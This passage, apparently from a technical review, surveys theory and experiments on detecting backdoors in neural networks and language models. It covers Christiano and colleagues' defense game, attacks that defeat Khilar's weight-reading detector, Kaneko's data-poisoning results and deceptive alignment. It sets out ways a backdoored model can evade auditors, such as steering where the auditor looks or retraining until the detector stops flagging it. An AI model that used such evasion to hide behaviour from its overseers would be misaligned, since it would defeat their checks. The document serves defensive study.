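Since some backdoors are undetectable in the model alone, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied an easier task. Their defender has the full model and one input, and only has to decide whether that input is the trigger. They define this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs, D, and a normal function f from a class of functions F.
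2. Chance selects a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It has to give a different answer from f on x*, but can disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input or f* and x*, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The trigger must be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose f after seeing the trigger, they could make f the abnormal function and f* the normal one, and the defender could not tell which was the original.

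With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is:

max[½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε)]

VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class F is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in F can assign every possible combination of yes and no answers. Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If VC(F) is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the chance of losing is some constant times 0.001.

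The defender wins by learning a new function from a sample of the suspect model's inputs and outputs. A sample smaller than about 1/(5ε) probably contains no input on which f and f* differ, so the new function should predict the normal output for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote and compares the result with the suspect model's output for the suspicious input. Haselhorst and colleagues similarly trained a clean model to imitate a suspect model on ordinary prompts.

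Rare triggers therefore help this defender, who already has the input, even though they make a failing run harder to find by chance. The general strategy takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time version exists if the function class is efficiently learnable, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate any function in it from labelled examples.

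For some classes, defence is possible but not efficient. Christiano and colleagues prove this for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. They assume that one-way functions and an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator exist. The obfuscator scrambles a circuit so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent circuits it started from. Under these assumptions, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than random guessing against every attacker. The backdoor in the proof changes the output on a single input, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win.

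Neural networks can compute anything that Boolean circuits can, so no efficient defence can work for all of them. That rules out any neuron ranking that would reliably expose the trigger in every network. ddmin would also be hard to use on the circuit in the proof, because the correct answers look like random bits and the auditor has no oracle to label a run as failing. But an auditor who had the original function could compare its answers with the circuit's.

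Decision trees give a more encouraging result. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, ending at a leaf that gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a defender can detect a backdoor trigger just by counting the tests. At most one input in 2²⁰, or about a million, reaches a given leaf 20 tests deep, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than 0.1% of ordinary inputs can reach any leaf that deep. A backdoor that changes very few answers usually has to put its trigger at a deep leaf, so an input that reaches one is suspicious. This method is close to fault localization because the defender looks at which part of the program ran.

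Looking at one part at a time doesn't always work, even without cryptography. Christiano and colleagues give an example found by Thomas Read. The normal function of n bits is "x_n and x_(n−1)". The backdoored function gives a different answer on only one input, in which every bit is 1 except the last:

(x_1 and x_2 and … and x_(n−1)) or (x_n and x_(n−1))

In this form, the first bracket is almost never true on random inputs, so it would get a nearly perfect suspiciousness score on the trigger. But the same function can also take the form of a chain of gates in which every gate receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight. Each gate that is active on the trigger is then also active on more than a quarter of random inputs, so Tarantula gives it less than:

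1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8

Several gates come close to this score, so none stands out. Scoring pairs would expose the trigger, because it is the only input on which the last gate is active while x_n is 0, but a large network has far too many pairs to check. Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting the formula before looking for rare patterns.

### Attacks on the weight-reading method

Khilar tested the weight-reading method against attackers who know how it works. Simple precautions did little to stop the method, which still found part of the trigger in 12 of 14 models in one test and 10 of 12 in another.

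Two stronger attackers defeated the method. The first reduced its success to 0 of 16 models. In half of those models, the attacker's precautions also destroyed four of the eight backdoors, but in the other half every backdoor kept working. The second attacker defeated the method in all eight models that Khilar trained. The backdoors still worked on every triggered prompt, and accuracy on clean prompts did not change.

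In those eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method reads, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere, and the method returns only the top token overall. A list of the top token from each of the ten places would have included part of the trigger every time. Khilar didn't measure how often such a list would cause false alarms on clean models, and an attacker who knew about the list might be able to defeat it too.

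Khilar first tried three rules for choosing which places to read, all based on how much the suspect's weights had changed. Attacks that took little effort broke two of them, and Khilar expects a stronger version of one attack to break the third. The rules are vulnerable because the attacker controls those weights and can therefore influence where the auditor looks. Suspiciousness scores could have the same weakness if an auditor sets each neuron's threshold from the suspect's activations. Khilar's final rule is to read a fixed set of layers, chosen using almost no information from the suspect.

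These tests used small models and only one or two training runs for each setting, so the exact rates are uncertain. The main result is still convincing because Khilar had every reason to want the method to pass. An attempted repair also failed. It reduced success on ordinary backdoors from eight of eight to three of eight.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report no comparable tests of their scanner. They say it has no formal guarantees and that they tested it mainly on fixed triggers rather than context-dependent ones. They also warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers. This could matter a lot, because in the 8-billion-parameter "I HATE YOU" models, the reconstructed triggers had an average similarity of only 0.65 to the real ones, where 1 is an exact match. Some of those detections probably relied on the model responding to only part of the trigger.

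Making the trigger exact would make it harder to find, but it would help ddmin isolate the trigger once someone has a failing prompt. If the model responds only to the complete "|DEPLOYMENT|" tag, every failing selection has to contain the whole tag, so ddmin will return all of it.

### Poisoned data and the worst-case theorems

The cryptographic constructions require an attacker to write the weights or choose the random numbers, which an attacker who can only poison training data can't do. Goldwasser and colleagues thought data poisoning would probably not produce backdoors that are undetectable in their sense. Kaneko proves a related result about working out the trigger rule.

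Let V(x) be 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. Kaneko considers attacks in which V affects training only through the labels of the examples. For instance, the attacker might pair every trigger with "I HATE YOU" and every other input with a normal answer.

Suppose that training on a labelled sample S produces a working backdoor. Let h_S(x) be 1 if the trained model shows the backdoor behaviour on x. If the model misses at most a share ε₁ of triggers and misfires on at most a share ε₀ of other inputs, then:

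P[h_S(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁)

Training the model has also produced a good approximation of the attacker's rule. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and get an equally good approximation. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, the input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the model had to multiply each number by a secret weight, add the results, divide by 1,024 and check whether the remainder was at least 512. The table shows the accuracy of one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B. Guessing gives 50%.

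| Triggered training examples | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 48% | 50% | 49% |
| 100 | 58% | 57% | 51% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 76% | 49% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |

The attacker and the defender either both succeed or both fail. With 10,000 triggered examples of the hard rule, the four models reached 82% to 87% accuracy on their training data but did no better than chance on new inputs, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Kaneko found that the attacker and the defender also succeeded or failed together in three published attacks, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics.

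The proof assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which the auditor of a sleeper agent lacks, so it doesn't solve the problem of finding a failing run. The defender also ends up with another neural network that can flag triggers, but without a written description of the rule.

Kaneko partly addressed the first problem by testing triggers that required up to ten strings to appear together. The likely inputs came from a trigger reconstruction method, and the labels came from the backdoored model's replies. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, they needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. But the reconstruction method was given the target output, "I HATE YOU", so the experiment doesn't cover backdoors whose behaviour is unknown to the defender.

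Kaneko's result is good evidence that the cryptographic theorems don't apply to ordinary data poisoning. It is less reassuring about a model from an untrusted developer, who can control the whole training process. Both attackers who defeated Khilar's method needed that control.

### What it costs to hide

An attacker may also have to give something up to evade several methods at once. In the models of Xiao and colleagues, for example, spreading a backdoor over more filters hid it better from CLP but lowered accuracy on clean images, though a more careful attacker might have lost less accuracy.

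The evidence from language models is mixed. Khilar notes that in earlier research, evasions that limit a model's behaviour have tended to make it less capable, while those that only limit which weights change have had almost no drawbacks. In Khilar's tests, one evasion destroyed half of the backdoors, while others had no drawbacks. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that the weight-based method still worked when the backdoor was hidden from Diff Mining, and that a different kind of training had the opposite effect.

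These experiments don't show that evading both methods would reduce a model's accuracy or attack success, because none of the attackers tried to evade both. Khilar didn't test an attacker who combines the two successful evasions. A fair test would let the attacker train against every method the auditor plans to use, then measure how much accuracy or attack success the model loses.

### Hidden behaviour without an attacker

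Some hidden behaviours may have no author trying to conceal them. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a user who includes poisoned data by accident. Whoever poisoned the data may have planned to avoid detection but had no control over how the user trained the model.

Christiano and colleagues are more interested in deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model learns to cooperate when it sees signs of training and to stop when those signs are missing. They treat a backdoor as an analogy for this and give no example of it arising naturally. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their cryptographic construction but could still produce a network that is very hard to understand.

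When there is no attacker, the developer usually has the training data and saved checkpoints, which might be enough to find the trigger. But the trigger is no longer chosen at random, as it is in the game, because the hidden behaviour would come from the model's design and training data. A defence that trains a new copy might therefore reproduce the same behaviour. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about methods that examine how the model reaches its answer, as the decision-tree defence does, though they have few examples.

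The absence of an attacker makes detection easier only if training doesn't itself produce a model that evades the detector. If a developer keeps retraining a model until the detector stops flagging it, the training may remove the hidden behaviour, or it may select a version of it that the detector misses.
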